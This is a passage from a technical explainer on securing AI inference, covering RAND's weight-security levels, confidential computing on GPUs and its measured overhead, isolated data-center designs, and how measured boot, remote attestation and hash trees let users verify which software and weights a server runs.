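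RAND's security levels address the theft of model weights and explicitly exclude model integrity, so a company could meet the SL4 benchmark and still steer the model's answers or read its customers' prompts. The levels also assume that the AI company is the defender, but a user may need protection from that company.

Reaching a level doesn't guarantee protection against theft either. RAND defines a system at most levels as one that can "likely" stop the relevant attacks, and at SL5 as one that someone could plausibly claim would stop most of them. RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It found 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another.

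The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as sensible precautions than as tested predictions. RAND has since applied the same five classes of attacker to algorithmic insights (the research ideas behind a model), which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

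### How confidential computing protects a running model

One point on which RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly was the value of confidential computing, which runs the model inside a TEE. In mid-2024 RAND still considered the technology unready for production. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs now support it across up to eight GPUs in one machine. On a server with Intel processors, a prompt takes this path:

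1. The prompt arrives encrypted and enters a confidential virtual machine. Intel's processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never holds, and detects attempts to corrupt, replay or rearrange the contents.
2. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the prompt, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again for the GPU. The encrypted copy passes through a part of memory that the host can read.
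3. The GPU decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that hardware firewalls close this region to the host's operating system and the cloud's administrators.
4. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they encrypt the activations they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.
5. Each new token returns to the virtual machine over the encrypted link, and the software encrypts the answer for the user.

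The GPU decrypts the weights in the same way when the service starts. The model's owner can refuse to supply the decryption key until the machine has proved by remote attestation that these protections are on.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter design in which only the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip) can decrypt the data, and the main processor forwards encrypted messages. NVIDIA's design also needs a TEE on the main processor. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) counts this as a weakness of Blackwell GPUs, because their memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's TEE. A successful attack on the processor could therefore undermine the GPU's protection too.

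### What the host still sees and controls

The operator of a confidential machine still supplies its power, network and storage. The operator can see when the virtual machine reads from disk and can run the same traffic analysis as an eavesdropper on the network. Confidential mode turns off some fine-grained GPU timers and profiling tools that could leak protected data.

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can't read the virtual machine's memory, copy unencrypted weights from disk, or attach ordinary debugging tools to the protected software. The operator can still turn off the machine, block its network or refuse to start it. The protection doesn't cover side channels, physical attacks, a malicious software image from the model provider, or flaws in the code that runs the model.

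According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include a TEE that resists physical attack. Confidential mode in a commercial GPU doesn't cover physical attacks, so turning it on doesn't meet the SL4 benchmark by itself.

The exclusion of malicious software images may matter more to users. The operator can still make every change in the table of configuration changes before the protected machine starts. A cloud company that only rents out the hardware can't add hidden steering to a running confidential machine, but the developer who supplies the software can build it in. Confidential computing therefore protects users well against the machine's owner but much less against the company that wrote the service, unless someone checks the software.

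### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead on one machine with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. They ran the same models from the same disks and changed only whether the protection was on. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing that the overhead is low.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard software settings | 34–39% |
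| One GPU, modified software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, the GPU still does arithmetic at nearly full speed. Much of the slowdown comes from submissions, the instructions the main processor sends to give the GPU its next piece of work. Confidential mode encrypts each one, and the time per submission rises from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

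One test ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on vLLM, a widely used serving program. The software made about 185 submissions for each step, in which the model produced one new token for each of eight requests. The extra time for these submissions added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Output fell by about a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The added time per step is fixed, so serving more requests together spreads it over more tokens. Asad and Grunseid expect steps to take about 15% longer at production scale.

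Recording a whole step and replaying it with one submission nearly eliminates the slowdown from confidential mode. In a synthetic test, the GPU took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the processor issued every instruction separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed a recording. Tinfoil's audit of GLM-5.1 was slow because its tool had to switch replay off.

The 34 to 39% loss with standard settings on one GPU has a related cause. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies each new token back to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish, and it was busy only 57% of the time, down from 74%. Moving the copying to a separate worker process removed almost all of the loss. Operators who install unmodified software may therefore conclude that confidential computing slows serving much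 more than it needs to.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs adds overhead that better software can't remove. Measured bandwidth fell by 10 to 18%, and small messages took about four times as long to arrive. A model split across GPUs has to combine partial results at every layer, and this takes up the largest share of time while the GPUs read the prompt. Longer answers spread that overhead over more tokens. In one series of tests with a 1,024-token prompt, the performance loss fell from about 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token answers, though the second figure was nearer 3% in repeated tests.

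Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss of speed and kept 94% of the speed, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results. Training slows down more because it requires far more of this exchange. The range of 10 to 13% excludes one training run in a lower-precision format, which took 24% longer.

NVIDIA published its own tests on a newer machine, with a 397-billion-parameter model and software that included similar fixes. It advertises that protected inference reaches "up to 98%" of normal speed, but only two of the 14 settings reached 98%. Losses ranged from 1.0 to 7.5%, with an average of just under 4%. NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so it benefits from low reported losses, as Confidential.ai does, but in both sets of results well-configured inference loses a few percent. NVIDIA also says that slow submissions are often the larger cause.

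The tests by Asad and Grunseid don't show that the protection withstands attack. They also cover only one machine, and some models need several. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data must go through the main processor at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows a large deployment.

### Cutting the machine off

Confidential computing limits what the operator can learn from having access to the machine. Isolation limits who and what can reach the machine, including people who might attack the chips directly. Designers usually propose isolation to protect weights from foreign states, and it restricts the service much more than confidential computing does.

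Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard, published in March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025. The draft's named contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, although being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of published work, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its main use case is an AI company that is close to automating its own research, and its staff may be the main users of its most valuable models.

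The company's protected network has no connection to the outside world. It contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and run the models. Each enclave must be in a single building. It accepts only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, so researchers can't experiment by typing commands into it. Code that the models write for research runs elsewhere in the protected network, in confined environments. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone works in the secure areas.

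The most distinctive requirement is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits, and the hardware lets out one million bits per second. Copying the weights would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{10^{6}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}$$

even if the thief used the whole connection and nobody noticed. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes per token. This is plenty for a research group. A public service that needed a thousand times as many tokens would need a limit a thousand times higher, and the weights could then leave in a little over two hours.

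Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave. To save capacity, they suggest removing the model's reasoning text from answers before they cross the boundary. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

The draft also identifies an attack in which a thief extracts the weights by combining several individually approved operations. Current accelerators have no defense against it. Chips that prevent it take years to develop, so the Task Force asks companies to start working with chipmakers now so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

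RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents an SL5 design for trained models that RAND says can be built with proven technology. The facility consists of strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, hardware that passes data in only one direction, so a diode that brings prompts in can't also carry weights out. Designers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the critical parts meet their specifications.

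The newer design can offer stronger guarantees partly because it has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides published in March by a RAND researcher and a consultant, describes a similar data center that tolerates delays and interruptions, runs special-purpose equipment and keeps few people on site. Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding security controls to a general-purpose data center.

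Fixed software would also make it harder to alter the model's configuration after launch. But the people who approve the software at the start could still include hidden steering, and the facility would be slow to receive new misuse filters or security fixes. This kind of isolation suits a government office that needs a dependable model for sensitive work, but it offers little to customers of an ordinary chatbot, whose provider couldn't operate under these restrictions.

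### What official guidance requires

Official guidance sets more modest goals. The security commitments in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the most capable models. Under them, signatories should define which attackers their protections must withstand, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect. The first two groups are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3.

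*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), numbered SP 800-239. NIST published it in July 2026 and accepted comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as groundwork for later guidelines. Private companies may use it voluntarily. It covers only the computing environment, and another project deals with buildings, power, staff and suppliers.

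Guo and Tomlinson divide a data center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. They warn that a malicious customer might escape from a virtual machine and reach the host or another customer's memory. An attacker could also exploit flaws in the hypervisor, or use the surrounding software to intercept data or manipulate weights. They call for end-to-end encryption, strict identity and access controls, monitoring of the model's input and output tokens, and sometimes physical separation from outside networks. High-security centers may also limit the speed of their gateways, much as the SL5 draft does for weight enclaves.

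The draft makes operators, customers and model owners jointly responsible for security. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, observes that the draft's discussion of specific measures focuses more on operators. This emphasis fits poorly with confidential computing, where the monitoring the draft asks for would have to run inside the TEE.

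## Measured boot and remote attestation, step by step

Confidential computing keeps a machine's operator out of its memory, but somebody still chooses the software the machine boots. A remote user needs a record of that choice that neither the operator nor the developer can falsify. The machine builds this record as it boots, and the chip later signs it.

### Recording what a machine loads

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel starts the applications. Anyone who replaces an early stage controls all the later ones, because each stage decides what runs next.

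With secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next and refuses to start it if no approved party has signed it. An old signed version with a known flaw may still start, and a remote user learns nothing from the check. With measured boot, each stage hashes the next and stores the hash in a protected register, then starts the next stage whatever the hash is. This leaves a record that the user can compare with what they expected. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the IETF's general architecture for this kind of checking, uses the same three stages as an example and stresses that a bootloader must not be able to alter the record of itself.

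The register enforces this because software cannot write a value of its choice into it. Software can only extend it:

$$\text{new value} = H(\text{old value} \,\|\, \text{hash of the component})$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. On Intel's confidential machines, $H$ is the SHA-384 hash function and the registers that software can extend start at zero, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023).

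A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how this works. Suppose the firmware has the hash 12, the kernel 45 and the application 83. Instead of using SHA-384, each update multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new hash and keeps the last two digits. The register starts at 0, and the firmware changes it to 12. The kernel gives $7 \times 12 + 45 = 129$, so the register holds 29, and the application gives $7 \times 29 + 83 = 286$, so it ends at 86.

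| What the machine loads | After one component | After two | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), kernel (45), application (83) | 12 | 29 | 86 |
| The same, with an altered kernel (46) | 12 | 30 | 93 |
| Firmware, application, kernel | 12 | 67 | 14 |

Altering the kernel changes the result, and so does loading the original components in a different order. Adding the three hashes would not reveal the reordering, because the sum is 140 either way.

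An attacker could easily cheat the toy function by loading one more component with the hash 35 after the altered kernel, since $7 \times 93 + 35 = 686$ would bring the register back to 86. With SHA-384, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a component. The altered kernel can't erase its own entry either, because the bootloader recorded it before the kernel ran, and the kernel can only add more entries.

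Nothing measures the first stage, so everyone who relies on the record has to trust that stage. Engineers call it a root of trust, and chip makers try to put it in hardware or read-only memory, where attackers can't easily change it.

### What Intel and AMD measure at launch

Users of a confidential virtual machine don't trust the hypervisor that starts it and assembles its initial memory, so a protected part of the processor has to measure that memory as the hypervisor hands it over.

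AMD's system for confidential virtual machines is called SEV-SNP. On AMD chips, a small separate processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, does the measuring. For each page of initial memory, it hashes together the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, the page's address and type, and the permissions attached to it. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from Confidential.ai, the same code loaded at another address or in another order gives a different result. In a typical setup the final value, the launch digest, covers:

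- the virtual firmware, which runs first inside the virtual machine
- the Linux kernel and its command line
- the initial ramdisk, a temporary file system that the kernel uses early in the boot
- the starting state of the virtual processors, which determines where execution begins

The Secure Processor leaves the contents of a few pages out of the digest. It writes fresh random keys to one of these pages at each launch and includes only that page's address in the digest. If it hashed the keys too, two launches of identical software would produce different digests, and nobody could calculate the expected value in advance.

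Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), spreads the record over five registers. Before the virtual machine starts, the TDX module, Intel-signed software that isolates these machines from the hypervisor, hashes the initial pages into one register in 256-byte blocks, along with their addresses. It then permanently closes that register. The virtual machine's own software extends the other four.

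| Register | What it usually records |
|---|---|
| MRTD (closed before the start) | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware data and configuration |
| RTMR1 | Kernel, initial ramdisk and boot parameters |
| RTMR2 | Applications |
| RTMR3 | Reserved |

The virtual firmware records the kernel's hash in RTMR1. Altered firmware could load one kernel and record the hash of another, and RTMR1 would look correct. The alteration would still change MRTD, which the firmware can't modify, so a user who wants to verify which kernel was loaded has to check both registers.

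Neither company's launch measurement covers files that the machine reads from a disk or downloads once it is running, unless the measured software also checks and records them. The machine usually loads model weights at this stage, so they need additional protection.

### What the signed report contains

Anyone can send a user a hash, so the user needs proof that it came from the chip. On an AMD machine, the software inside the virtual machine requests a report of about one kilobyte from the Secure Processor. The request is encrypted, so the hypervisor can't change it on the way.

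Intel's TDX module first returns a report sealed with a key that never leaves the processor, so the report can be checked only on that machine. A protected Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, then checks the seal and replaces it with an ordinary digital signature, producing a "quote" that anyone can check from anywhere.

| Part of the report | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One launch digest | MRTD and the four runtime registers |
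| Firmware version | Secure Processor firmware and processor microcode | Security version numbers for the processor and TDX module |
| Debug flag | A bit in the launch policy | A bit in the virtual machine's attributes |
| Caller's data | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |

The debug flag matters because a host that is allowed to debug the virtual machine can read its memory. The software inside the virtual machine chooses the 64 bytes of caller's data, which the chip signs along with the rest of the report. *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds, describes these bytes as typically holding a random number from whoever requested the report.

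Reports also contain details that only some users need. An Intel quote includes a measurement of the TDX module itself and, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) lists, fields for the machine's owner and the owner's configuration. AMD's current format shows whether the machine completed a check for duplicate memory addresses at start-up, which AMD added in response to attacks that tricked the processor into using the same memory twice. AMD's reports normally identify the individual chip. Some cloud companies don't want outsiders to recognize their machines, so AMD also issues them keys that leave out the chip's identity.

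### Checking the report

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) points out that Intel provides a way to confirm that a quote came from a genuine Intel platform but expects customers to judge its contents. The same division applies on AMD. The user's program sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and then runs six checks on the report it gets back, each of which blocks an attack that the others can miss.

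**Certificate chain.** The program must first check that the signing key belongs to a real chip. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. Intel's chain is similar, but Intel issues certificates for certain machines only after the operator registers them. If the program skips this check, an operator could run the service on an unprotected server, copy the approved measurement into a forged report and sign it with their own key, and the program would accept it. Asad and colleagues recommend building AMD's root certificate into the checking program, because a program that downloads it each time might receive a fake one from an attacker on the network.

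Chip makers publish revocation lists of certificates they have withdrawn. Someone who has extracted the key from a broken chip can sign false reports that pass every signature test, and programs that verify reports use these lists to reject that key. Researchers have already extracted such secrets from an early generation of SEV-SNP processors.

**Firmware version.** The host operator controls which firmware the machine runs and may be able to reinstall an older release with a known vulnerability. The virtual machine would then start with the right measurement, but the operator could break into it. To prevent this, the program requires a minimum version. AMD makes the version hard to fake by deriving the signing key from both the chip's built-in secrets and the firmware version, so a key for one version can't be used to work out the key for another. After an update, a machine may briefly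 run the new firmware while still signing with the old key, until AMD's certificates cover the new version. The program should therefore apply its minimum to the version used to derive the signing key. It should also reject any machine whose debug flag is on.

**Nonce.** A signed report stays valid indefinitely. An operator could save Monday's report, restart the machine on Tuesday with software that copies prompts, and keep handing out Monday's report. The nonce prevents this because Monday's report can't contain a number that the user's program chose on Tuesday. Birkholz and colleagues also describe signed timestamps, but many TEEs have no clock and would have to trust the host's. A nonce proves only that the chip signed the report recently. The measurements in the report date from the last boot, which may have been weeks ago.

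**Reference value.** The program has now verified that a genuine, up-to-date chip has just signed the report, but an operator could produce such a report while running any software it chose on a genuine machine. The program therefore has to compare the measurement with the expected value for an approved deployment. On Intel machines, it has to compare every register it relies on.

**Connection key.** An attacker could set up an ordinary server and persuade the user's program to connect to it. The attacker would forward the nonce to a genuine machine running the approved software and return that machine's report. The report would pass every check so far, and the user would then encrypt prompts to the attacker. To prevent this relay attack, the software inside the TEE creates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the caller's data. The user's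 program then confirms that the hash matches the key at the other end of its connection. *Intel TDX Demystified* describes one arrangement in which the server places its quote inside the certificate it presents when the encrypted connection opens, so the check fits into an ordinary TLS handshake.

A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash exactly fill the 64 bytes of caller's data. Software that needs to commit to more can put the details in a longer document and include only that document's hash. The key also limits what an operator can do with an old report, because replaying it helps only someone who also has the private key for the public key identified in that report.

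All of these checks happen after the virtual machine has started. AMD's optional identity block allows an earlier check. The software's owner signs the expected measurement in advance, and the Secure Processor refuses to launch a machine that doesn't match it, much as secure boot blocks unapproved software. Later reports also include a hash of the owner's key. A user's program can check for that hash instead of maintaining a list of every approved release, but it will then accept anything the key's holder signs.

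### Adding the GPU

The processor's report covers the virtual machine but not the GPU on which the model runs. If a user checked only this report, the operator could attach a GPU with its protected mode turned off, and the prompts and weights would be readable in the GPU's memory.

The GPU therefore produces its own report, signed with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for its encrypted model service, lists the checks on this report, which cover the measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver, whether the GPU started with debugging disabled, and whether confidential mode is active. An NVIDIA online service compares the measurements with the company's signed reference values and returns a signed verdict.

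A good GPU report isn't enough, because an operator could present one from a well-configured GPU that has nothing to do with the service. The user also needs to know that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine. Birkholz and colleagues discuss the same problem for what they call a composite device, such as a large network router with many circuit boards. One board collects the evidence from the others and sends it on, along with evidence about how the parts fit together.

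In an AI server, software in the confidential virtual machine can set up the encrypted channel to the GPU, collect the GPU's report and send it out with the processor's. The user can rely on that software to report the GPU it actually uses because the launch measurement covers the software. If the processor's report fails verification, the GPU's report proves little, since unknown software might have fetched it from a different GPU. If the server spreads the model over eight GPUs, all eight GPUs must pass verification.

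Newer hardware moves part of this check into the connection between the chips. With AMD's Trusted I/O, the virtual machine verifies a device's identity and firmware before the device can directly read and write the machine's private memory. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google's TPU 8tx, a system built on Google's own AI chips and announced in fall 2026, relies on AMD's processors for a similar check of each chip. It also notes that key security details remain unpublished, so outsiders can't yet judge how good the check is.

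### Who does the checking

So far the user's program has done all the checking, but it can also leave most of that work to a specialist. The IETF architecture names the parties involved. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict, for example by sending a prompt. The chip maker is an endorser, because it vouches for the hardware with its certificates. One party can fill several of these roles.

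Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. In the background-check model, the relying party forwards the evidence to a verifier, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former employers. In the passport model, the attester first sends the evidence to the verifier itself, receives a signed result and presents it to anyone who asks, as a traveler shows a passport that a government issued earlier.

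Cohere uses both, depending on the processor. In either case the customer runs a small program, the Cohere OHTTP proxy, which checks the attestation and then encrypts each request to a key that exists only inside the attested machine. Cohere's load balancer forwards these requests but cannot read them.

| | AMD machines | Intel machines (passport) |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | The proxy, with NVIDIA's service for the GPU | Intel Trust Authority, an online service |
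| What the proxy receives | The raw evidence, answering its own nonce | A signed token naming the policy that matched |
| How recent it is | New evidence each time the proxy fetches the connection key | The token expires after a few minutes |

Passports simplify the work of the relying party, which has to check one signature and trust one verifier instead of understanding every chip's report format. They also make the verifier a point of failure. Birkholz and colleagues note that the process breaks down if the verifier is unreachable, and a dishonest or hacked verifier could approve a bad machine. To address the risk of a bad verifier, Intel uses what it calls Faithful Verification, in which its own protected hardware attests that the verification service is running unmodified code. This helps a customer who fears a rogue employee at the service. It does much less for a customer who doubts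 Intel's chips, although that customer would have no reason to accept an Intel machine's evidence anyway.

The verifier's independence from the operator matters more. In the double-blind evaluation of Gemini, a Google service verified the attestation of Google's own machines. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, have since announced that customers of Confidential Space, Google's service for joint work on private data, can have Intel Trust Authority do the verification. This option would help with a similar project.

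The background check on AMD machines removes most outside verifiers, but the customer depends on the proxy, which Cohere supplies, and a faulty proxy could approve anything. Cohere's list of trusted components includes the customer's own environment, so a careful customer would examine the proxy as closely as the server.

### Where reference values come from

Before a verifier can check a measurement, someone must work out the reference value it should match. If the operator publishes only the number, a match shows only that the server runs whatever software the operator measured. To link the number to code people can read, the developer publishes the source and makes the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets the same file, byte for byte.

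This takes some care, because a compiler that arranges code differently on each run, a library whose version isn't fixed or a date stamped into a file will each change the hash. Once the files match, the reviewer feeds them into a tool that repeats the chip's calculation. For AMD, the open-source program sev-snp-measure takes the firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, command line and number of virtual processors, and returns the expected launch digest. The digest covers each virtual processor's starting state, so the same software needs a different reference value on a machine with more virtual processors.

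Cohere publishes the source of its server image and builds it reproducibly. Some lower layers remain closed, including firmware from the hardware vendors and cloud platforms. Attestation can show that those components are genuine and which version is running, but customers can't read their source code.

Most users will rely on someone else to rebuild a server image. That works only if everyone receives the same reference values, which is why AEGIS requires its operator to record each release in a public log. The operator can add entries to such a transparency log, but nobody can remove or change one without detection, because hashes link the entries, somewhat as they do in a measurement register. Cohere signs each new set of reference values and records the signature in Rekor, a public log for software releases. The customer's proxy installs a new set only after verifying the signature.

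A log makes a release harder to hide. An operator who adds a bad release to the log leaves public evidence, but this deters the operator only if outsiders examine new entries soon enough to warn people.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known deployment of these ideas is an Apple service that handles requests too demanding for the models on Apple's phones and computers. In *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, Apple says it aims to keep users' data from everyone else, including its own staff. The servers use Apple's own chips and have no remote shells or general-purpose logging.

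The servers combine secure boot with measurement. Code can run only if it appears on a list that Apple has signed for that particular server, and the server's security processor loads the list in a way that prevents later changes. The servers also prevent running software from generating new code. These restrictions make the measurement more useful than a record of the boot alone, because the server can't start an unlisted program after it boots.

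Apple enters the measurements of every production release in a public append-only log. A user's device encrypts the key to its request only for servers whose attested measurements match an entry in the log, so a server running an unlisted release can't read the request. Apple also publishes the software for inspection within 90 days of the log entry or once relevant updates are available, whichever comes first.

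Devices can therefore send requests to a release that nobody outside Apple has yet examined. The log does stop Apple from later publishing a harmless version in its place, because the published file must match the measurement already recorded. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can check the log's consistency, download the files for each release and run a release in a virtual machine on a Mac with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

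However, Apple publishes only part of the source code. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the servers run the published source. This is correct, but researchers can still match the compiled files to the log and analyze them. That is slower and takes more skill than reading source code. Users of Private Cloud Compute therefore have strong evidence that every server runs a publicly listed release, and weaker evidence about what each release does.

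Attestation also can't rule out an attacker who physically breaks into one server, so Apple tries to make such an attack hard to aim at a particular person. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the requests don't identify the user. A load balancer that doesn't know who is asking chooses a small group of servers, and the device encrypts its request for only those servers. Someone who compromised one server would see a small, arbitrary share of the traffic.

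In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple still controls which software its devices accept. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat each vendor's protections. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

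Google is taking a similar approach with its Private AI Compute service. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to check the software before sending personal data.

### What a successful check establishes

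If all the checks pass, the user's program has verified that a genuine chip with acceptable firmware launched a particular set of bytes, and that the key on its connection belongs to the machine that launched them. The reference value links those bytes to a release that somebody can inspect. As Xie and colleagues pointed out, the checks don't show whether the software behaves well.

This limit applies even to software that experts examine closely. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute's code, which lets an attacker trick a program into using files outside its intended folder. The researcher who found it earned $150,000. A user's device will still accept a logged release with such a flaw, because the hash comparison checks only that the release is one Apple listed. Public inspection can find the flaw and prompt a fix.

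The measurement describes the machine as it was at launch. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the approved software, the launch measurement stays the same, and a new report with a fresh nonce will still pass verification.

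## Extending attestation to weights, settings and decryption keys

The launch measurement doesn't cover the model's weights, because the server usually reads them from a disk after it starts. The host operator controls that disk and could swap the weights without changing the signed report.

Hashing the weights before loading them doesn't guarantee that the server loads the same weights. The host's hypervisor could supply the correct file during the check and a different one when the serving software reads the disk again. A publisher's signature has the same weakness if the software verifies it only once, after the download. The server has to check the weights when it uses them, or keep the checked copy in protected memory.

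### A hash tree over the weights

Tinfoil (2026), the company whose containers Pour Demain used to study GLM-5.1, checks the weights as the server reads them. Its open-source tool, Modelwrap, builds a hash tree. It cuts the data into 4-kilobyte blocks, hashes each one, and packs the hashes into 4-kilobyte nodes, each of which holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes. It then hashes the nodes and packs those hashes into further nodes until a single node remains. The hash of that node is the root.

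For a model with 140 gigabytes of weights, the tree has four levels of nodes:

| Part of the tree | Number of 4 KB pieces | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 | 140 GB |
| Lowest level of nodes | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 17 | 70 KB |
| Top node | 1 | 4 KB |

The hash tree's nodes add about 1.1 gigabytes, or 0.8% of the original size, which agrees with Tinfoil's measurements. To check one block, the computer hashes the block and the four nodes above it, a total of 20 kilobytes, and compares each result with the entry one level up. To hide a change to a single weight, someone would have to change the hash above it, then the node above that, and so on up to the root.

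The root is only 32 bytes long, so it fits on the kernel command line, which the launch measurement covers. Modelwrap works in four steps:

1. It downloads one fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the published checksums and packs them into a read-only disk image. Anyone who repeats this step gets the same image.
2. It builds the hash tree and computes the root.
3. The operator puts the root on the kernel command line and starts the confidential virtual machine.
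4. When the serving software reads the weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks every block. If a hash doesn't match, the software gets an error instead of the data.

Android phones have used the same mechanism since 2013 to detect changes to their system files. The serving software needs no modification, so Tinfoil can run the ordinary version of vLLM. A customer can run Modelwrap on the public model and compare the root with the one in the attested configuration. If they match, the operator can't have swapped in a smaller model or a lower-precision file.

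Building the image took 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for one of 554 gigabytes, but the operator does this only once. The dm-verity checks made loading take about 80% longer on fast disks when every block had to come from the disk. Tinfoil expected a newer Linux kernel to speed up these reads by about 35%. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity no longer affects the speed.

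Modelwrap also works for secret weights, though customers learn less from it. The developer publishes the root and keeps the files private. Customers can confirm that they get the same weights every day, but they can't connect the root to a model they know or tell whether the developer altered the weights before computing the root.

The hash tree also covers only the data on disk. Serving programs can convert weights to a lower precision while loading them, so an operator could use a start-up option to serve a compressed model from a correct file. The measurement has to include the software and its options too.

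### A signed record for each answer

Modelwrap lets a customer check a server before using it, but gives the customer nothing to show a third party later. For example, a hospital that wants to prove to a regulator which model produced a piece of advice needs a record that ties the advice to that model.

In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such records on a server with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For each answer, the software in the confidential virtual machine hashes the question, the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the response. It commits to these hashes in the caller's data, along with the GPU's attestation and a challenge from the requester. Intel's hardware signs this data and the virtual machine's measurement. In a longer conversation, the record also includes a hash of all earlier questions and answers.

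The researchers compared the running time with and without the record, on the same protected machine:

| Model | One answer | Session of 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s → 43.3 s | 227 s → 256 s |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.1 s → 40.6 s | 471 s → 490 s |
| Phi-4-Mini | 13.4 s → 29.9 s | 233 s → 249 s |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report the overhead for one answer as 46 to 66%, but they calculate it as a share of the total time, including the overhead. Llama took about three times as long with a record as without one. Almost all of the extra time went into hashing the 15-gigabyte model, which took 27 seconds for one answer and 28 for the whole session. A provider would therefore want to hash the weights once and use the result for many answers.

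Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, published in September, do this. Their system lets several parties who distrust each other put questions to a model about private data, so each party wants proof of what the model did with its data. The software hashes the weights at start-up, which takes 58 to 65 seconds for models of seven to nine billion parameters, and keeps them in protected memory. It then signs a record for every answer:

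$$\sigma = \text{Sign}\big(H(\text{system prompt},\ \text{inputs},\ \text{model},\ \text{output}),\ \text{nonce}\big)$$

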